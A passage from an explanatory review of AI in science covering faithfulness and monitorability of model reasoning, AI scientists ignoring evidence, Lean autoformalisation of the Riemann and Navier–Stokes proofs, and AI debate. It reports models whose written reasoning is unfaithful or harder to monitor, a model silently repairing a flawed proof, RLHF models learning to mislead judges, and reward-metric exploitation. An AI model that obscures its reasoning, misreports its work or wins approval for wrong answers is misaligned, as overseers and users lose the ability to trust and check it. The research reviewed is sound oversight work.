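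Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which still occurs but has become less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and described a "substantial decrease" in how well a reader can monitor it. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests. It said Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of past models.

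The developers run different tests on private data, so these statements do not support a ranking. But the reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind make it risky to assume that written reasoning will become a better guide as models improve.

### What AI scientists do with their evidence

Written reasoning can also show whether an AI scientist works scientifically. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks were routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the ions in a solution.

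Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the written records as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update of a belief or a commitment to a hypothesis. It also linked steps that depended on one another. A hypothesis with no link to any test therefore showed up as an untested claim. The table shows how often some patterns appeared:

| What the record shows | Share of records |
|---|---|
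| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and then does not use it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The choice of model affected the results far more than the software that organised its work. Showing an agent the first steps of a successful run helped with routine tasks, but on the hardest hypothesis-driven tasks it helped only when those steps made up nearly the whole solution.

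Ríos-García and colleagues may overstate how much evidence the agents ignored, because the labels describe only what an agent wrote. If written reasoning often omits a cue that changed the answer, it may also omit a measurement that did. Some results also need no comment. Unused evidence was most common in routine work, where the agents did best, at 82% of records compared with 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks. The model that applied the labels was also one of the three studied, and all three are old by late 2026. The untested hypotheses are harder to explain away, because a test is an action and would normally leave a trace in the record.

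Eulig (2026), in *Position*, uses the phrase "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" for cases where agents get the right result for the wrong reason. The agents in the study had to find a way to tell muons (heavier relatives of electrons) from electrons, using the arrival times of photons at a simulated detector in ice. One measure known to work is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one.

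Three agents instead measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this worked well, with an average share of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. But in their own data, the share arriving within the first nanosecond was lower for electrons (0.17) than for muons (0.37). The measure had worked because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the event's duration, so most of the light fell into its opening part. At 25 metres the numbers of photons were similar, and the difference in shares disappeared.

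Eulig found this kind of failure in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. Telling the agent to follow five steps, including challenging its own conclusions, seemed to prevent the failure in Claude, which had no cases in five runs. But both Gemini models failed under the same instructions. In another condition, the instructions included a false statement about the physics. All five Claude agents rejected it based on the evidence, but one then defended its chosen measure with claims that its own tables contradicted.

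The proposed check turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about a condition it did not rely on, such as another distance, and compares that prediction with the data. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required someone who already knew the right measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven cases does not show how many new ones they would catch. Eulig also classified the runs alone, and all of them came from a single simulation, so the results show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

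Eulig assumed, without testing it, that the agents' explanations reflected their real reasoning. If that is right, the explanations were faithful but false, and a planted cue would not have exposed the error. A prediction test can expose it, but only with new cases from different conditions, because even the wrong explanation predicts well at 10 metres.

### People misreport their reasons too

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process by which such agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce until training targets reasoning itself. One reply is that human scientists would fail the same standard. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, though it was close to a planted cue. The biologist Peter Medawar argued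 in 1963 that the standard scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work.

The strength of the reply depends on how a reader uses the account. If other laboratories can repeat an experiment, it hardly matters where the idea came from or whether the scientist remembers its origin correctly. In that case, an AI scientist's account need not be perfectly faithful either.

Sometimes, though, readers rely on the account itself. They may read, for example, "We excluded three samples because they were contaminated." If the real reason was that the samples spoiled the result, the reported effect may not exist. An AI agent's files can show that it removed the samples, but not why. AI systems are also more likely than human scientists to make the same mistakes as each other, so a thousand copies of one model may all leave out the same reason.

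Researchers can test a model's explanations in a way they can't test a person's. They can put the same question to the model thousands of times, with and without a cue, and measure how often its explanation leaves the cue out.

### Knowledge that has no word yet

An AI system may also use a concept that nobody has a word for. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself without human supervision, so its concepts need not match human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and chose positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving them.

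The grandmasters' improvement is a kind of prediction test, and they learned from examples instead of a definition. The concepts came from AlphaZero's internals, so their accuracy did not depend on any self-description from AlphaZero. The evidence is thin, since there were only four players and practice alone might have helped them. Still, it suggests that people, or at least experts, can learn some knowledge that goes beyond existing human concepts. If a concept proves useful, people can name it later.

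Carter, a computational biologist, worries in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that people will be unable to use some discoveries because they cannot interpret them well enough. Chess players already trust engines whose moves they cannot fully understand, because the engines are plainly better players, and Carter asks whether scientists will give AI systems the same authority. Discoveries could become harder to interpret if AI systems do research mainly with one another and develop their own conventions, or exchange hidden states (the lists of numbers they hold internally) instead of text. Mathematics has a version of this problem in proofs that a computer accepts but people cannot read.

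Chess is a limited comparison because people trust an engine for winning games under fixed rules, where anyone can see who won. A scientific claim usually has to hold in conditions that nobody has tried. Still, Carter's own example, the diabetes drug metformin, shows that people can use a discovery without fully understanding it. Millions have taken the drug over more than 70 years, although its mechanism is still partly unknown. Carter replies that metformin emerged from a long chain of human experiments, but a company could put an AI-designed drug through animal studies and clinical trials too.

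Without a mechanism they understand, doctors would find it much harder to judge whether a drug that worked in trials on adults with healthy kidneys is safe for a child or for someone with kidney disease.

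## Translating between written proofs and formal proofs

Mathematics allows the clearest comparison between natural language and a formalism, because the same result can be proved in both. Mathematicians write proofs in English and equations for other people to read. A person, or now often an AI system, writes a proof in Lean for a computer to check. A mathematician with an unreadable Lean proof is better off than a doctor with a drug that works for unknown reasons, because the theorem holds in every case it covers. But the mathematician may still not know why it holds, and an English proof that comes with the Lean code may give a different argument from the one the computer checked.

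### Proving a theorem and translating its proof

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. The system succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of that statement. In the second, the Lean version must also preserve the meaning of the text, including its definitions and argument.

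One of their examples shows the difference. The theorem is that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. This is true, but the written proof uses the wrong factorisation:

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At $x = 0$, $p$ is 1, but this formula gives −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. This proves the theorem because a square is never negative and $x+1$ is not negative when $x \ge -1$.

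Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Such a proof can be this short (the code is an illustration, not the model's output):

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
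  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorisation, and the command `ring` checks it by multiplying out. Lean would reject that line if the factors were wrong, so a faithful translation would have failed and exposed the mistake. Instead the model repaired the proof, and a user who learns only that Lean accepted it may go on believing the original, incorrect argument.

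The repair happens because such systems revise their code until Lean accepts it, without comparing the code with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

A correct argument can also change in translation. In another example, the written proof that a certain sum is never negative first changes coordinates to make a matrix diagonal. The Lean proof skips that step and uses the matrix's symmetry directly. This is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't check whether the original method works.

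Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, list four conditions that a faithful translation has to meet. Lean can check only two of them.

| Condition | Who can check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every step follows by Lean's rules | Lean | The wrong factorisation of $p$ |
| The proof has no gaps | Lean | A placeholder called `sorry` in place of a step |
| The formal theorem means the same as the written one | A person or another model | A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros |
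| The formal proof follows the written argument | A person or another model | The repaired proof about $p$ |

The Fermat example comes from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a formal version that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because $a = b = c = 0$ satisfies the equation when $n = 3$. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because the wrong statement can then be proved.

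Translation often changes a theorem's meaning. Jana and colleagues cite a test on research-level theorems in which Lean accepted 61.8% of the best system's statements, but only 11.2% matched the original meaning. In their own test, Anthropic's Claude Code got the meaning right for 41.9% of theorems, and for 79.8% with their software added. A theorem counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. These scores do not measure whether the formal proof follows the written argument, and Jana and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to check that.

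Sometimes the code omits the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file together could easily assume that they match.

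In the spring of 2026, Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of the books. Meta had reported that 56% of the book's target statements were formalised, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof without a paper

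The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers except $s = 1$. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, and it gives tight control over how many primes there are up to a given size.

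On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, which Alpöge had guided towards the approach. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages.

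The certificate came a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) It answers four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any AI-written Lean code:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on it more than a year earlier, so Alpöge and Claude did not set their own target.
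2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement, or only one that looks like it? Two independent tools found an exact match.
4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

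Torres notes that there was no mistranslation to worry about because there was no written proof. The remaining task was to find out how the formal proof works.

A human-written attempt that appeared on the same day was easier for mathematicians to read but harder to check. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Torres reports both stories. Computers checked the 17 million lines of Lean in a day, but months of expert reading had not established whether the 940 pages of prose were correct.

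### Writing the Riemann proof in English

Work on a readable account began immediately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to both. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

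These gaps in the written account cast no doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof is complete. Rubinstein's own checks confirm that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. But a reader of all 265 pages still has to take the thirteen hypotheses on trust.

Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, so it is partly an AI translation in the other direction, from Lean to English. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translations in this direction are no easier to check. Lean cannot check whether an English paragraph matches the code, and an appealing but wrong explanation of a true theorem would be hard to spot.

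On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the formal proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's group also made a more readable edition, which is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines. Even the compact edition would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page.

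An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), takes another approach, dividing the argument into 14 components and linking each step to the Lean source. In its brief outline of the proof, a hard estimate from number theory limits how large certain sums over primes can get across long ranges of numbers. A zero with real part above ½ would eventually break that limit, so there are none. The zeta function's symmetry would pair any nontrivial zero with real part below ½ with one above ½, so those are ruled out too.

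A mathematician learns from this outline that nearly all the difficulty lies in the first step. The Lean certificate does not show this, because the checker verifies every line in the same way. The readable accounts so far are partial, however, and none can replace a full written proof.

### Navier–Stokes: a paper and a proof that differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to these equations can blow up in finite time, meaning a flow can start out smooth and later develop infinite values. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof.

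Producing the Lean proof took 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares this with an older rule of thumb of 40 hours of human work for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research page takes 20 times as long, formalising the written proof by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate compares people's working hours with the running time of an AI system that may have done many things at once. Even so, doing the work by hand would hardly have been practical.

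Bastounis and colleagues examined whether the Lean proof translates the paper. Their clearest mismatch is in a lemma about solving an equation $N\varphi = F$. Here $F$ is a smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), and $N$ takes the derivative in one fixed direction. Write $N^{-1}F$ for the solution, and $\|G\|_{C^m}$ for the largest size that a function $G$ and its derivatives up to order $m$ reach. The two versions are:

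$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

So the Lean statement is weaker than the paper's, because it requires five extra derivatives of $F$ to control $m$ derivatives of the solution, while the paper's requires four.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative of $F$ than the written proof because it uses a sum whose terms shrink faster than necessary. Both proofs split $F$ into waves, one for each point $k$ on a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution weakens this bound by $m$ powers of $1+|k|$, and solving the equation weakens it by one more, which leaves $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. The sum of $(1+|k|)^{-s}$ over the grid is finite when $s>2$, so $s=3$ is enough. The Lean proof uses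 $s=4$, so it needs $m+5$ bounded derivatives.

Here the paper's argument looks right, and the Lean code is merely wasteful. Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it, but they never say that the paper is wrong. The final theorem is unaffected, because the Lean proof derives it from the weaker lemma.

They found a larger mismatch in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. GPT-6 Astra located each mismatch in just over three minutes, although the researchers had told it which passages worried them. Models can introduce mistranslations, but they may also be useful for finding them when someone asks them to check.

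The published paper needs refereeing like any other, but it is hard to referee. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the paper's prose "mostly incomprehensible", though they have little doubt that the result is correct.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard it is to resolve ambiguity in mathematical text. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, $p_e$, the author defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

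$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The remark is school algebra, but it makes sense only if $n_e$, the smallest $n$ without a solution, exists. If every $n$ has a solution, $n_e$ refers to nothing, and a faithful translator would have to decline to translate the remark.

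The theorem is that, when the list contains all such polynomials and $k$ is at least 9, no algorithm can tell for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, not even one that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, Bastounis and colleagues get ever harder versions, with no upper limit. They informally describe faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

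The result assumes a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or by saying that none exists, and must be right for every text in an infinite family. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", though such a translator will sometimes fail to translate a text that makes sense. People have no general method for these cases either.

The theorem therefore probably doesn't limit everyday practice much. An author who defines the smallest number with some property normally has to show that such a number exists. The translator then only has to translate that argument, and Lean can check it. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, since anyone who compares the two bounds can see that one is four and the other is five.

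The same example also shows a more practical problem, which is that Lean can accept a translated remark about a number that does not exist. In Lean, the usual command for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Take the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$. Every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ does not exist. But a translation that uses this command gives $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and the remark becomes $4 = 4$, which Lean accepts.

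### What a human audit found

People have to check the prose if Lean cannot. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews the evidence on ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. An OpenAI model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. The audit draws on 18 assessments, each of one chapter.

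No confirmed error remains in any main result, but the reviewers checked to different depths, and some chapters had only one assessment. Chapter 8 got the worst reviews. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one wanted major revisions because some passages of analysis were too compressed to verify. Its main result has a Lean proof without placeholders, so the complaint is about the written argument, not whether the theorem is true.

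One objection turned out to be a copying error. In Chapter 6, a reviewer found what looked like a mistake in a condition on the average of

$$\mathbb{P}(\overline{W_i} \mid W_D)$$

where the bar over $W_i$ means that the event does not happen. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after seeing the typeset page. An AI translator that reads extracted text could make the same mistake and formalise the wrong condition.

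Sienicki and Sienicki recommend distinguishing between the statement in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement that a company advertises. They also count later work as evidence. Two papers have reused the mechanism behind one of OpenAI's constructions, and another proves a stronger theorem that implies one of OpenAI's results if the definitions match. Reuse is good evidence that other researchers have understood a proof, since they had to adapt it.

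### Linking each sentence to the code

Translation could also help people read proofs. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that attaches a Lean proof to a written one step by step. A coding agent, instructed to establish the same facts in the same order as the written proof, first writes the Lean proof. Another model links each written step to its block of code. The system then identifies which earlier facts each step uses, and runs the proof on numbers that the reader chooses.

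One of their examples is the theorem that $x^2 - 1$ is not prime for any whole number $x$ above 2, because $x^2 - 1 = (x-1)(x+1)$. For example, $x = 5$ gives $24 = 4 \times 6$. If the reader moves a slider to $x = 2$, the result is $3 = 1 \times 3$, which is prime. The interface marks the steps that fail, so the reader can see why the theorem needs $x$ to be above 2.

In a study with 16 people, those who used the tool gave more correct and more detailed answers about the proofs than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the tool users' descriptions of the proofs. The study was small, and the prototype handles only fairly simple algebra with numbers as inputs. A language model links the calculations to sentences in the written proof, so it could put a correct calculation next to the wrong sentence.

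The method avoids some of the trouble with the Navier–Stokes paper by requiring the Lean proof to follow the structure of the written proof from the start, instead of accepting any proof that compiles. This may be difficult to scale up, because the requirement rules out shortcuts that make formal proofs easier to find.

Mathematicians can already have AI systems check their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for doing this with a subscription to a leading model, and uses Lean to improve research before publishing it. Mathematicians who check their own papers already understand the argument, so they can notice if the Lean version uses a different one.

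### What is a correct but unread proof worth?

Hales (2026) holds in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilisation. On this view, a formal proof has great value whether or not anyone enjoys reading it, because an engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true.

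Avigad and colleagues reply that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. Their example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude formalised in 13 million lines over 11 days. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the code added little certainty, and they expect it to have little lasting value. In another project, on packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team found it easier to discard the AI-written code and start again, still using AI, than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues want large formal libraries that people can build on.

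Others are more concerned with the prose. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new, and accuses OpenAI of neglecting that duty. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding. If machines can produce proofs without understanding, Sanderson suggests, universities should give academic credit for original explanations as they have for proofs. At present, the incentives favor proving a theorem over explaining it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they write it up in a form that others can follow.

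In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has worked on the Euler and Navier–Stokes fluid equations, ranks three AI-assisted results that appeared together on 20 November by how "digested" they are. He puts the blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, first because it had a paper that people could read. The blow-up proof for Navier–Stokes without any outside force is second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is last because it had only its Lean code. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge for help.

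Asking the author can work well. Lean had already checked the proof of an earlier fluid result that Tristan Buckmaster had worked on with Alpöge, but it took a conversation to get the main ideas across. Buckmaster explained them to Tao by telephone in September. Tao (2026) called this "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities" and summarised the strategy in a short post. The strategy is to keep adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and let the slower parts of the flow amplify them.

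Tao's strongest worry is that an unexplained solution can spoil a good problem as a source of further advances. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes question might do this. The answer has little practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and cannot do. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they hoped to invent while solving it.

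The Riemann hypothesis differs in that many published theorems assume it. Those theorems now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand the proof, and for now has a partial guide, an atlas and at least 76,000 lines of code to work from.

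## Arguing and reviewing

Lean can check a proof because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Scientific arguments outside mathematics rarely work like that. A biologist who argues that a drug works offers evidence that makes the conclusion more likely, but a colleague can accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Gómez-Pérez wanted AI systems to take part in such arguments and evaluate arguments made by other people.

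### The parts of an argument

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts, and researchers still use the scheme. The main parts are a claim, the grounds for it, the link that makes those grounds count in its favour, and possible objections. The case for ripasudil, the eye drug that Robin suggested, divides up like this:

| Part | In the case for ripasudil |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ripasudil makes retinal cells clear more debris |
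| Grounds | Treated cells took up more fluorescent beads than untreated cells |
| Link | Cells that take up more beads would also take up more debris |
| Objection | Cells may handle beads and debris differently |
| Answer | Repeat the experiment with fragments of light-sensing cells |

A system that answers only "ripasudil" may be right, but it gives other scientists no reason to believe it. The link between evidence and conclusion needs the most care because writers tend to leave it out. "Treated cells took up more beads, so the drug helps to clear debris" reads like a complete argument, and a reader may not notice the assumption that cells which take up more beads also clear more debris.

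### Testing models on scientific arguments

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) examines whether models that reason well about mathematics and code can also handle scientific arguments. The paper is dated September 2025 but appeared in November 2026, and the strongest models in it, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones.

There were seven tasks, using grant proposals, research papers and peer reviews. Four of them asked the model for labels. The table gives accuracy first and then the F1 score for the labels (all in per cent):

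| What the model has to decide | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences in a grant abstract make a testable claim | 96.0 / 92.0 | 93.5 / 91.0 |
| Whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant | 99.0 / 49.8 | 94.5 / 43.5 |
| Whether relevant evidence supports or refutes a claim | 86.0 / 86.5 | 86.5 / 87.0 |
| Whether an author's reply to a reviewer agrees, disputes or does neither | 49.5 / 53.3 | 32.5 / 38.9 |

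The 99% in the second row is misleading. About 98% of the examples in that dataset are irrelevant, so a program that always answers "irrelevant" would do nearly as well. One small model the researchers trained reached 99.5% accuracy with an F1 of 33.25%. If F1 is the plain average over the three labels, a model would get exactly that score by calling everything irrelevant, because it would score almost 100% on that label and zero on the other two.

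The last row is the most worrying because Gemini did no better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time with three labels. A system that cannot tell whether a reply concedes or disputes an objection will struggle to follow an argument.

In the other three tasks, the models wrote a rebuttal to a reviewer, a summary of several reviews, and an answer based on passages from papers. The results for o3 do not support Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's conclusion that models can reorganise existing arguments but cannot construct new ones. On BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a text's meaning with that of a human-written version, o3 scored 84.3 for rebuttals and 83.9 for summaries. Measures of shared wording gave low scores on all three tasks, but a good rebuttal may share few words with the one the author wrote, and nobody read the models' rebuttals to judge their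 quality.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code. That would require comparing the same model before and after such training, but the study compared o3, Gemini and much smaller Llama models.

It does show that special training helps. The researchers gave Gemini the correct answers, had it write a few sentences justifying each one, and trained small Llama models on 3,000 of these examples. Then they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, beat o3 at telling agreement from dispute. But this method teaches a model to justify answers that somebody else has already settled, so it may not teach honest reasoning.

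The reward had parts for correct answers, consistent reasoning, reasoning traceable to the source text, and the right format. When the researchers trained the smaller model without the part for consistent reasoning, its accuracy at finding claims rose from 84.75% to 99%. They suspect that a model may exploit weaknesses in the metrics when it isn't required to be consistent.

### Rewarding a system for winning

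Gómez-Pérez proposed a simpler reward, given for winning scientific discussions. A system wins by convincing a judge, and it can get better at that without being right more often.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions before and after such training (the numbers are made up):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 62 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 54 | 59 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 12 | 23 |
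| Discussions won | 66 | 82 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 72% |

The system wins 16 more discussions but gets only two more answers right. Anyone who relies on the judge is now worse off, because more than a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval in a standard way and had people with limited time judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone.

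Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information quickly. Scientists reviewing work in their own field should be harder to fool than members of the public discussing politics, but a referee who is short of time can't check everything either.

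One could instead reward the system only when later experiments confirm its argument. This fits the purpose better, but experiments can take years and training needs many examples. A faster alternative is to have an opponent argue against the system.

### Debating before a weaker judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers while a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each debater earns its reward by winning, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

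Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story, but the judge saw only their arguments and their quotations, which software checked against the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Wen's group found the reverse with reading questions from the same collection, and the presence of an opponent in the debates may explain the difference.

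*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found a less general benefit. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But debate gave them a clear advantage over answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

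Those experiments are dated, since they used models from 2024 or earlier. Later work has moved closer to scientific questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge factual claims about Covid-19. Those who saw two AI systems debate were about 10 points more accurate than those who had one AI adviser. Sceptics, who most needed the help, gained only about 5 points, while people with mainstream beliefs about the disease gained about 15.

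A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that the honest one knows there is a mistake but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover–Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have one debater divide a claim into smaller claims while the other assigns each a probability. They prove that an honest debater can then win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes, roughly, that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Many scientific arguments combine a lot of weak evidence, and it is unclear how often they would meet this condition.

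Debates about research are also harder to settle than the reading tests, where the story contained the answer. In a dispute over how two enzymes control sleep, for example, both debaters may be wrong, and the answer may depend on something nobody has measured. The debate would then be most useful if it produced an experiment that both sides accept as a test, with each stating in advance which result would make it concede. Rewarding debaters for proposing such experiments would suit science better than rewarding them for winning.

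### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist already uses debate to choose among its own hypotheses. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist*, a 2025 preprint by Gottweis and colleagues, describes a ranking agent that compares hypotheses in pairs. It uses simulated debates with several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single-turn comparison for the others. Each result changes both hypotheses' Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

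If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

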